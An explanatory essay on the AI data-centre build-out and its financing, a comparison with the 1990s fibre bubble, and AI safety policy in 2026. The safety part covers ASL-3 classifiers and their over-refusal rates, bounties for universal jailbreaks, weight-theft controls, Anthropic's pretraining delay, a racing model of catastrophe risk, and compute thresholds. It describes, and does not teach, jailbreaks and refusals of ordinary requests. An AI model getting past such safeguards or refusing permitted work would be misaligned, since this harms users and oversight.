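In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that a data centre takes two to three years to build and that new power lines in rich countries take four to eight. Companies reserve chips and electricity years ahead. Google's parent, Alphabet, had $924bn in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026.

Small errors in a forecast growth rate become large over the years it takes to add capacity. Suppose a company needs three years to build and expects demand to double every year. It has to start building now to reach eight times its present capacity. If demand grows by 50 per cent a year instead, it will reach only 3.4 times its present level, and 58 per cent of the capacity will stand idle. If the company builds for 50 per cent growth and demand doubles each year, it will have to turn away 58 per cent of the business.

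The cost of idle capacity depends on what the company has built. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2bn: $5.6bn for computing equipment, $2.2bn for the building and $0.4bn for the power supply. Alphabet expects servers and networking equipment to last six years, and data centres seven to 40. On that six-year schedule, if the campus stood unused for three years after the equipment arrived, the equipment would lose half its accounting value, or $2.8bn. The building and grid connection would keep most of their value if somebody still wanted computing there.

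The same lifetimes indicate how much revenue the build-out needs. Alphabet spends about 65 per cent of its infrastructure money on servers and networks. If all four companies do the same and their buildings last 20 years, the roughly $730bn they spend in 2026 will cost

730 × (0.65/6 + 0.35/20) ≈ $92bn

a year in depreciation, before electricity and interest. Another year of spending at this level would add another $92bn. The companies also use this equipment for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, so AI does not have to earn all of it.

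### Who lends the money

Until recently these companies could pay for data centres out of their earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh expects capital spending by the four and Oracle to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. Over the 12 months to September, the four had $62bn left after capital spending, down from $209bn a year earlier. Microsoft is still financially comfortable, but some of its rivals are borrowing more, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026). Microsoft and Meta have both cut staff, but this frees only a little of the cash they need.

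Meta's two-gigawatt campus in Louisiana is an example of the newer arrangements. Meta sold 80 per cent of the equity to the investment firm Blue Owl for $2.5bn, and their joint venture borrowed $27.3bn, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. Debt therefore funds about 90 per cent of the project, and a fall of just over a tenth in its value would wipe out the owners' stake. Meta signed five four-year leases instead of one 20-year lease, so it can leave early, but it must then pay the landlord a guaranteed minimum value. Meta therefore still bears some of the risk of a wrong forecast, even though the debt is not on its balance sheet.

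Chip suppliers also carry some of the risk. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, signed a $6.3bn deal to buy capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave fails to sell before early 2032, Chicago Booth reports. Specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35bn against chips and other assets, and lenders who seize six-year-old chips from a bankrupt borrower are unlikely to recover much.

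### The fibre boom of the 1990s

Telecoms companies made a similar bet in the late 1990s, when they laid millions of miles of fibre-optic cable. Planners commonly said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.6-fold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, found from the available records that traffic on the main American networks was roughly doubling each year.

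Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold (12.6³) under the popular forecast but 8-fold (2³) if it doubled yearly, so the forecast is about 250 times too high. Odlyzko used "doubling" loosely, for any growth between 70 and 150 per cent a year, but even at 150 per cent, traffic would have grown only about 16-fold.

Internet traffic doubled every three or four months for a while in 1995 and 1996, as Odlyzko explains in *Internet growth*, but people kept repeating the figure after growth had slowed. Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. If traffic had grown that fast from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second around the clock, when most had modems that could receive at most 28,000. Yet in 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, cited the rapid doubling to analysts as proof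 that the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

Planners also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10 per cent of American long-distance capacity. Private data lines used 45 per cent and were growing by 40 per cent a year, while telephone calls used the other 45 per cent and were growing by 10 per cent. Over four years, total demand would therefore grow by a factor of

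0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.

This matches the growth Odlyzko reports in *What caused the telecom crash*. Over the same period, companies increased the length of fibre fivefold and better equipment allowed each fibre to carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew 500-fold.

The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reported that an estimated 95 per cent of the fibre was dark, or unused, by January 2002. A fibre manufacturer disputed such figures in Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, partly because averages hide peak use. Carriers argued that only fibre already connected to equipment counted as supply. But falling prices are hard to explain without a glut. A ten-year contract for one type of line cost $12m in 1999 and $1.8m about two years later, according to Deseret News. Communications of the ACM reports that more than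 60 telecoms companies went bankrupt and that the industry laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the following decade.

One of the bankrupt companies, Global Crossing, had used a reasonable forecast. It laid cables under the Atlantic and planned for demand to double each year, Odlyzko wrote in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, an online discussion among network engineers. The company assumed that competitors would struggle to obtain undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. They did not, and because many of them expected demand to grow much faster, they built far too much. Global Crossing's expansion on land added to its problems.

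People eventually used some of what the boom left behind. Odlyzko's impression was that much of the fibre never carried traffic because better fibre came on sale, but that companies pulled the new fibre through empty ducts laid at the same time as the old. Another engineer in the discussion thought most of the old long-distance fibre was still usable. Nobody offered a proper count. In either case, much of the benefit went to later owners and users rather than to the investors who had paid for the cables.

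### Forecasts of electricity demand

The internet boom also produced bad electricity forecasts. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that within a decade half of America's electricity could power the digital economy. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory soon estimated that office and network equipment used only 2 to 3 per cent. In 2010 data centres used about 2 per cent of the country's electricity. Computing had grown enormously, but its efficiency had improved almost as fast.

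Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States could complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. By his figures, a 200-megawatt campus running continuously uses as much electricity as 170,000 homes. At that rate, 183 gigawatts of data centres would use as much electricity as about 156 million homes, which is more than the country has. Adding up the requests that electricity companies receive would overstate demand, because developers often ask several companies to supply the same project before choosing a site.

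If a utility builds power lines for a data centre that never opens, regulators normally let it recover the cost from its other customers. Ohio changed this for AEP Ohio in 2025. The utility's large new data centre customers must pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they say they will need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Its list of proposed projects then shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the dropped projects may have been genuine and gone elsewhere, but developers had evidently requested a lot of power they were not prepared to pay for.

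Households can pay for forecast demand even when no one builds too much. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, holds auctions to secure enough power plants to meet the highest expected demand. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3bn to the cost of the auction for 2025–26.

*Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026) describes the opposition to this construction as heated. According to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire, voters in ten states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 ballot measures on 3 November 2026. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. If enough places restrict construction, the forecasts of electricity demand that helped provoke the opposition will turn out too high, whatever happens to demand for AI.

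### The effect on American GDP

The build-out has raised American GDP by less than its size suggests. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that data-centre investment had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. This investment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumed that imports supplied 75 per cent of it, leaving about 0.33 per cent of GDP for American producers. The estimated effect rises to 0.6 per cent when it includes the extra spending encouraged by higher share prices. Neither estimate includes any productivity gains from using AI.

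By contrast, Furman had earlier calculated that GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025 without data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg 2025). But subtracting one kind of spending from the total does not show how the economy would have grown without it. Some of the equipment was imported, and with less demand from data centres, interest rates might have been lower and other investment higher. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI investment contributed less to growth in 2025 once they allowed for imports.

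Furman's model implies that if the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. That would not be a recession, though Furman cautions that this is only one model.

### How shares react to news about AI

Investors can act on anticipated capability within minutes. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent, cutting its market value by almost $600bn, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it said had been cheap to train. Investors apparently feared that AI would need fewer chips. In February 2026 shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell by about 16 per cent in a day after Anthropic released add-ons for legal work. DeepSeek had not demonstrated an effect on Nvidia's sales, nor had Anthropic demonstrated one on Thomson Reuters's.

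Researchers measure such reactions with an *event study*, in which they take the change in a share's price and subtract the change they would expect from the movement of the whole market. If a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, and falls 5 per cent on a day when the market falls 2 per cent, the announcement can account for at most 5 − 1.5 × 2 = 2 percentage points. Even those two points may come from other news or from chance.

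Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, applied event studies to announcements about AI agents but called the exercise exploratory. Famous cases are a biased sample because people tend to forget announcements that did not move prices. The news is also hard to date. DeepSeek, for example, had released its model a week before Nvidia's shares fell. The shares regained about 9 per cent the day after the fall.

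Larger and better-documented share-price moves have followed financial results. In October 2026 Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 per cent in a day because its overall revenue and earnings missed expectations, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Investors were also worried about slower growth in search advertising. By then they were considering AI's current revenue and costs as well as what it might be able to do.

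### Is this another fibre boom?

The best reason to expect a different outcome is that many of the customers already exist. The fibre companies often ran out of money before they could connect customers to their networks, whereas cloud companies say they cannot build fast enough to meet their customers' demand. The biggest builders also have large, profitable businesses apart from AI. And if AI gets cheaper, people may find new uses for it, just as doctors ordered more scans when scanning became faster.

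But the rapid growth of 1995 and 1996 was also real, and extrapolating it was a mistake. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing as fast as they did from January to August 2026, their combined run rate would reach about $4.5 trillion two years later, or roughly 13 per cent of current American GDP. Their growth must slow, as Anthropic expects, but data centres already under construction will still open.

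Technical progress could also create a glut, as it did with fibre. If Meta achieves its tenfold improvement, the same chips will do ten times as much work, and more efficient training may further reduce the need for chips. Lower prices do not always create enough demand to fill the extra capacity. When the Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its crowded link to the United States in 1998, traffic briefly grew faster, then returned to its usual growth of about 88 per cent a year.

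A forecast 250 times too high is unlikely this time, because the companies can see their sales. A much smaller error could still ruin the more indebted builders. Global Crossing's failure suggests that even an accurate forecast would not protect a company whose competitors build too much. A crash would probably leave behind less of value than the fibre boom did. Ducts laid in 2000 could hold new fibre years later, but about two-thirds of spending on an AI campus goes on equipment with a useful life of around six years.

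## Safety measures taken before a danger is shown

Some AI companies have added safeguards against dangerous abilities that nobody has shown their models to have. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections to stop people from using it to make biological or chemical weapons, although it did not know whether the model could help them do so. In July OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run programs for the user.

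### When a company cannot rule out a danger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself, sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needs the stricter ASL-3 protections if it reaches a defined capability threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that it is far enough below that threshold. For weapons, the threshold is roughly the ability to significantly help someone with basic scientific training. A model with inconclusive test results therefore needs the stricter protections. Firms that cut staff in expectation of AI also acted without proof, but Anthropic had written down in advance what it would do if the evidence was unclear.

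The evidence on Opus 4 was unclear. In one of Anthropic's trials, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as people who had only the internet. The trial scored only written plans, so it could not show whether the help would carry over to laboratory work. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under the older ASL-2 standard.

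*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had concluded Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need Level 3 protections, but began work on them anyway in anticipation of later models. Because of this early start, the protections were ready for the next model.

OpenAI classed a model as "High capability" if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but treated it as "High capability" as a precaution. There were some warning signs. On one set of ten hard biology questions, the agent got four right, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, though ten questions are too few to settle much. OpenAI then treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way, again without definitive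 evidence.

### What the safeguards do and what they cost

Anthropic's main safeguard is *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. They are designed to stop long chains of instructions rather than single facts anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find *universal jailbreaks*, tricks that get past the safeguards consistently. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's agent refuses suspicious requests and sends some to experts for review.

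These protections are useless if somebody steals the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and runs the model elsewhere. Anthropic therefore introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which gives the company more time to notice a theft. If the weights take up two terabytes, copying them would take about four and a half hours at a gigabit a second, but 18 days at a hundredth of that speed.

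The classifiers burden users with higher running costs and wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic called the extra computing "moderate". *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at the company, had put it at 23.7 per cent, with an additional 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests refused. These refusals presumably affect biologists much more than accountants. By early 2026 Anthropic had a version that added about 1 per cent to computing costs and refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests. A company that had waited for proof of danger before starting would have had to rely on the cruder early version when it most needed an effective one.

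Outsiders judged the two companies' precautions mainly by what the companies said about them. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. A critic replied in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI had not said whether its security met its own standard, and that nobody outside the company could have disproved a claim that it did. The companies' safety rules are also voluntary, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out, so a company can rewrite them when they become inconvenient.

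In the best later test of the danger, a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI or only the internet on tasks like those needed to build a virus. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the researchers could not rule out that AI doubled the success rate on a typical task. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not turn many novices into capable virologists. This does not make Anthropic's decision a mistake, because the company had asked whether it could rule the danger out, and even a careful trial a few months later could not quite do so. Anthropic had said it might lift the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below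 the threshold, but it instead applied them to its next leading models as well.

### Anthropic delays its next model

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its *alignment*, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

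Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff off the teams that make models more capable, some of them to alignment work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) before using it to improve later models.

A reader replying to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one model and would have spent those weeks refining it anyway. Outsiders cannot check this, though it makes the staff transfers harder to explain. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building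 AI* (Parekh, 2026).

### How six weeks becomes three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this estimate is probably slightly too low.

The estimate comes from a simulation of AI research described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The simulation tracks *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in methods. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to replace a leading company's programmers, partly by extrapolating from how much AI already speeds up those programmers' work. In the simulation, better AI speeds up research, which in turn improves AI, so forecasters can slow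 one step and see how much later the milestones arrive.

Postponing one training run has little effect because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments with existing models and use what they learn in the later run. The company does lose six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made research 6 per cent faster, the loss is about 0.06 × 42 ≈ 2.5 days. The 6 per cent is illustrative, but the estimate can be this low only if having the next model slightly sooner brings little benefit.

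A waiting period delays progress more because it applies to every new model, and each late model makes the next one later. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a different brake, a cap on the share of a company's computing that it can spend on making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project's estimates for these measures are:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
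| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same milestones |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capability research from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

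Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's latest model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This gives some support to the arithmetic but none to the assumptions, which both estimates share and which matter a great deal. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI is slow to learn which research results will prove useful in practice. It put the automation of nearly all white-collar work in February 2029, compared with June 2027 when AI learned this as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes. Some errors cancel out because a delay is the difference between two runs of the same simulation, but when the forecast can move by 20 months, an estimate of two or three days deserves little confidence.

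Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a product released six weeks late can lose customers to a rival even if the research behind it was delayed by only a few days.

The delay could also be useful without slowing AI much. A hundred people working on alignment and security for six weeks would do more than 11 person-years of work. Better security could prevent a theft that nobody could undo, because a stolen model can be copied indefinitely. Amodei also hopes that rivals will imitate Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then took more interest in the same practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s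 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a good mechanism but objects that it works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which encourages everyone else to hurry too. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the slowdown trivial. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h near a cliff in fog, when the driver should stop.

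### Why competitors cut corners

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support international work on ways for everyone to slow down together. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already described that pressure mathematically in *Racing to the precipice* (2016).

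In this model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

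Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by going below *s* − *Δ*. That would give it a result worth almost *s* − *Δ*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile when

*s* − *Δ* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > *Δ*/*e*.

The leader therefore limits its safety level to *Δ*/*e*, its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, it could take every precaution and still win.

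If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. When *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams will both choose complete safety. If each team learns its own capability, *c*, but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), and the average chance of disaster rises from zero to 33 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the chance rises to 42 per cent. A team that knows it is just behind can be sure that a small cut in safety will put it ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands would only slightly improve its odds by making the same cut.

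Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more, but their formulas allow exceptions. If *μ* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, the risk is zero when teams have no information, 56 per cent when they know only their own capability, and 42 per cent when they know both. More competitors can also raise the risk. With the same values and no information, four teams would choose a safety level of only 0.5, giving a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

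In the model, there is one prize, safety always slows a team down, and teams choose once and can't make binding agreements. Each of these assumptions can be challenged. AI companies release products repeatedly and can react to one another. Customers may pay more for a reliable system, and Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper as the company worked on them. Teams in the model also know accurately how their precautions affect the risk, which no company does.

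Another reply is that the leader may be further ahead than it thinks. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. In the model, this corresponds to a large *Δ*. The argument addresses worries about China better than it addresses competition between American companies, whose leads over one another are short.

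The finding about information also covers only information about capability. If teams could verify one another's precautions, they could agree to keep *s* high and punish anyone who cheated. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the figures. Such reports would make promises about safety more credible, though they might also show rivals how close the race is.

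### How much companies spend on safety

AI companies do not publish comparable figures for safety and capability spending, so nobody can say how much they spend on one relative to the other. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a reporting format with invented figures, in which 64 per cent of a company's computing goes to capability research and 4 per cent to other research. The 4 per cent would include research unrelated to safety.

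Counts of papers and people are more reliable. *The state of global AI safety research* (Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, 2024) found that safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research papers between 2017 and 2022, although the number of safety papers more than quadrupled over that period. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Both figures depend on what counts as safety. Work that makes a model follow instructions better can make it both safer and easier to sell, so a company can classify it as safety work or product work.

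Forecasts of powerful AI have moved some resources towards safety, but companies have delivered less than they promised. In July 2023 OpenAI said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to learning how to control it. The company disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 staff is better evidence that expectations can change who works on what, because the company has already moved them. The figure would be more informative if Anthropic also said how many staff remained in capability teams and how long the transfers would last.

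Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking extra computing for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers makes their service worse but does not delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research gives safety work more time, but also postpones the better service that customers would get from stronger models. In Gan's main example, giving safety research more of the customers' share, especially early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. Also taking computing from capability research would lower the 51 and 14 per cent risks by less than one percentage point. This result weighs against the view that slowing down is essential, but it depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured well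 enough to model with confidence.

### Precaution, present harms and resilience

Critics of precaution argue that it turns speculation into policy and draws attention away from people AI is already harming. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the real problems were exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. AI companies also benefit when people believe their products are powerful enough to be dangerous.

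Experiments can partly test the claim that warnings about AI catastrophes draw attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI catastrophes made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms. However, a budget is harder to expand than attention. A government institute that hires a biosecurity expert may have to do without an expert on discrimination, and the experiments do not measure how often that happens.

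Precaution could also deprive society of the benefits of AI. The speculative forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would frighten investors and cause another AI winter. The rise in Anthropic's shares is mild evidence against this, though six weeks was probably too short to make investors panic.

Companies have reason to act before a danger is proven because some proof is unobtainable. No company can ethically ask novices to build a real weapon, so it has to rely on written plans, harmless substitutes and exam questions, which leave doubt even when researchers use them well. Safeguards also take time to build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that capabilities had recently advanced so fast that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. A company can usually remove an unnecessary filter later, but it can't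 recall a stolen model. As with the $1m safeguard in the earlier example, a small probability of harm can justify a cheap measure, though not necessarily an expensive one.

How far these measures should go depends on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would require many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. No existing test can determine which of them is right about the difficulty. A six-week delay is close to irrelevant if Lifland is right, while better security and a few months of careful work could matter a lot if Amodei is.

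Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan propose relying less on this kind of forecast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to determine how fast it changes society. They consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. Narayanan and Kapoor gave an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so much of the protection has to come from defences such as email filters.

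Many such defences are worth having even if the forecasts are wrong. Hospitals that can handle an engineered virus can also handle a natural one, and installing software updates promptly protects against human hackers as well as AI. These defences also protect against models from companies that ignore safety, which Anthropic's classifiers cannot do.

But slow adoption is less reassuring about attackers than about ordinary businesses. A bank may need years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal needs only one attack that works. Vaccine factories and laboratories that can detect new diseases also take years to build, so a government that wants them in time must still decide which dangers to prepare for before anyone has demonstrated them.

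## Laws that use training compute to predict capability

Legislators who want safety rules in place before a dangerous model exists have to say which models the rules will cover without having test results for those models. Most have used *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A developer knows this number roughly before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. In principle, an inspector can check it against how many chips the developer used and for how long.

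Compute also seemed to predict capability. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and other researchers working with OpenAI found that models got better at predicting text along a smooth curve as training compute grew. Each tenfold increase in compute, used efficiently, cut average prediction error by about 11 per cent. The curve didn't show when particular skills would appear, but bigger training runs generally produced more capable models, and legal compute thresholds are based on the expectation that they will.

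### The thresholds in force

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Tell the government about the training run, security and safety-test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
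| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; companies with revenue above $500m must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100m to train. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information, which makes a crude threshold easier to accept.

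For specialised models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the executive order set a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

### Estimating a model's compute

Anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the compute behind a language model. One is its *parameters*, the values that training adjusts. The other is the number of *tokens*, the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more operations per parameter to work out how to improve it. So

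operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵

operations, which is just below California's threshold and almost ten times Europe's. Another 2 trillion tokens would push it over 10²⁶. So would a second stage of training that added 5 per cent to the total, because SB 53 counts later stages too. The most important of these is *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for good answers. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only those.)

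### How the forecast ages

Researchers keep finding better training methods, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into a single scale and used it to estimate the gain in efficiency, at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only

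10²⁶ / 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²³

three years later, less than a twentieth of even the European threshold.

Small differences in the annual efficiency gain lead to large differences in the compute required after three years. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gain at threefold a year, which would leave the requirement at 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. It also cited evidence that efficiency rises tenfold every two to five years. At the slow end of that range, 1.6-fold a year, the capability would still need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the EU's rules to apply.

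Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year as the year before. Combined with the sixfold gain, that would cut the cost of training a capability from $100m today to about $210,000 in three years. With a threefold gain, the cost would fall to about $1.7m.

These calculations probably exaggerate how soon a small developer could catch up, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures, in which a new design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A gain measured on the largest models may therefore shrink when applied to a run 200 times smaller.

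### Frontier models below the threshold

Kaplan and McCandlish, who helped establish the link between compute and capability and later co-founded Anthropic, supplied some of the best evidence that the thresholds were out of date in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the compute used had typically been too high. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

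"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and one commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion of the disclosure, thinks Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded 10²⁶. If so, Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer in California and must publish a safety framework, but SB 53 does not require it to report on its smaller models. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. A more secretive company with equally efficient methods could release a leading model without telling the state anything about it.

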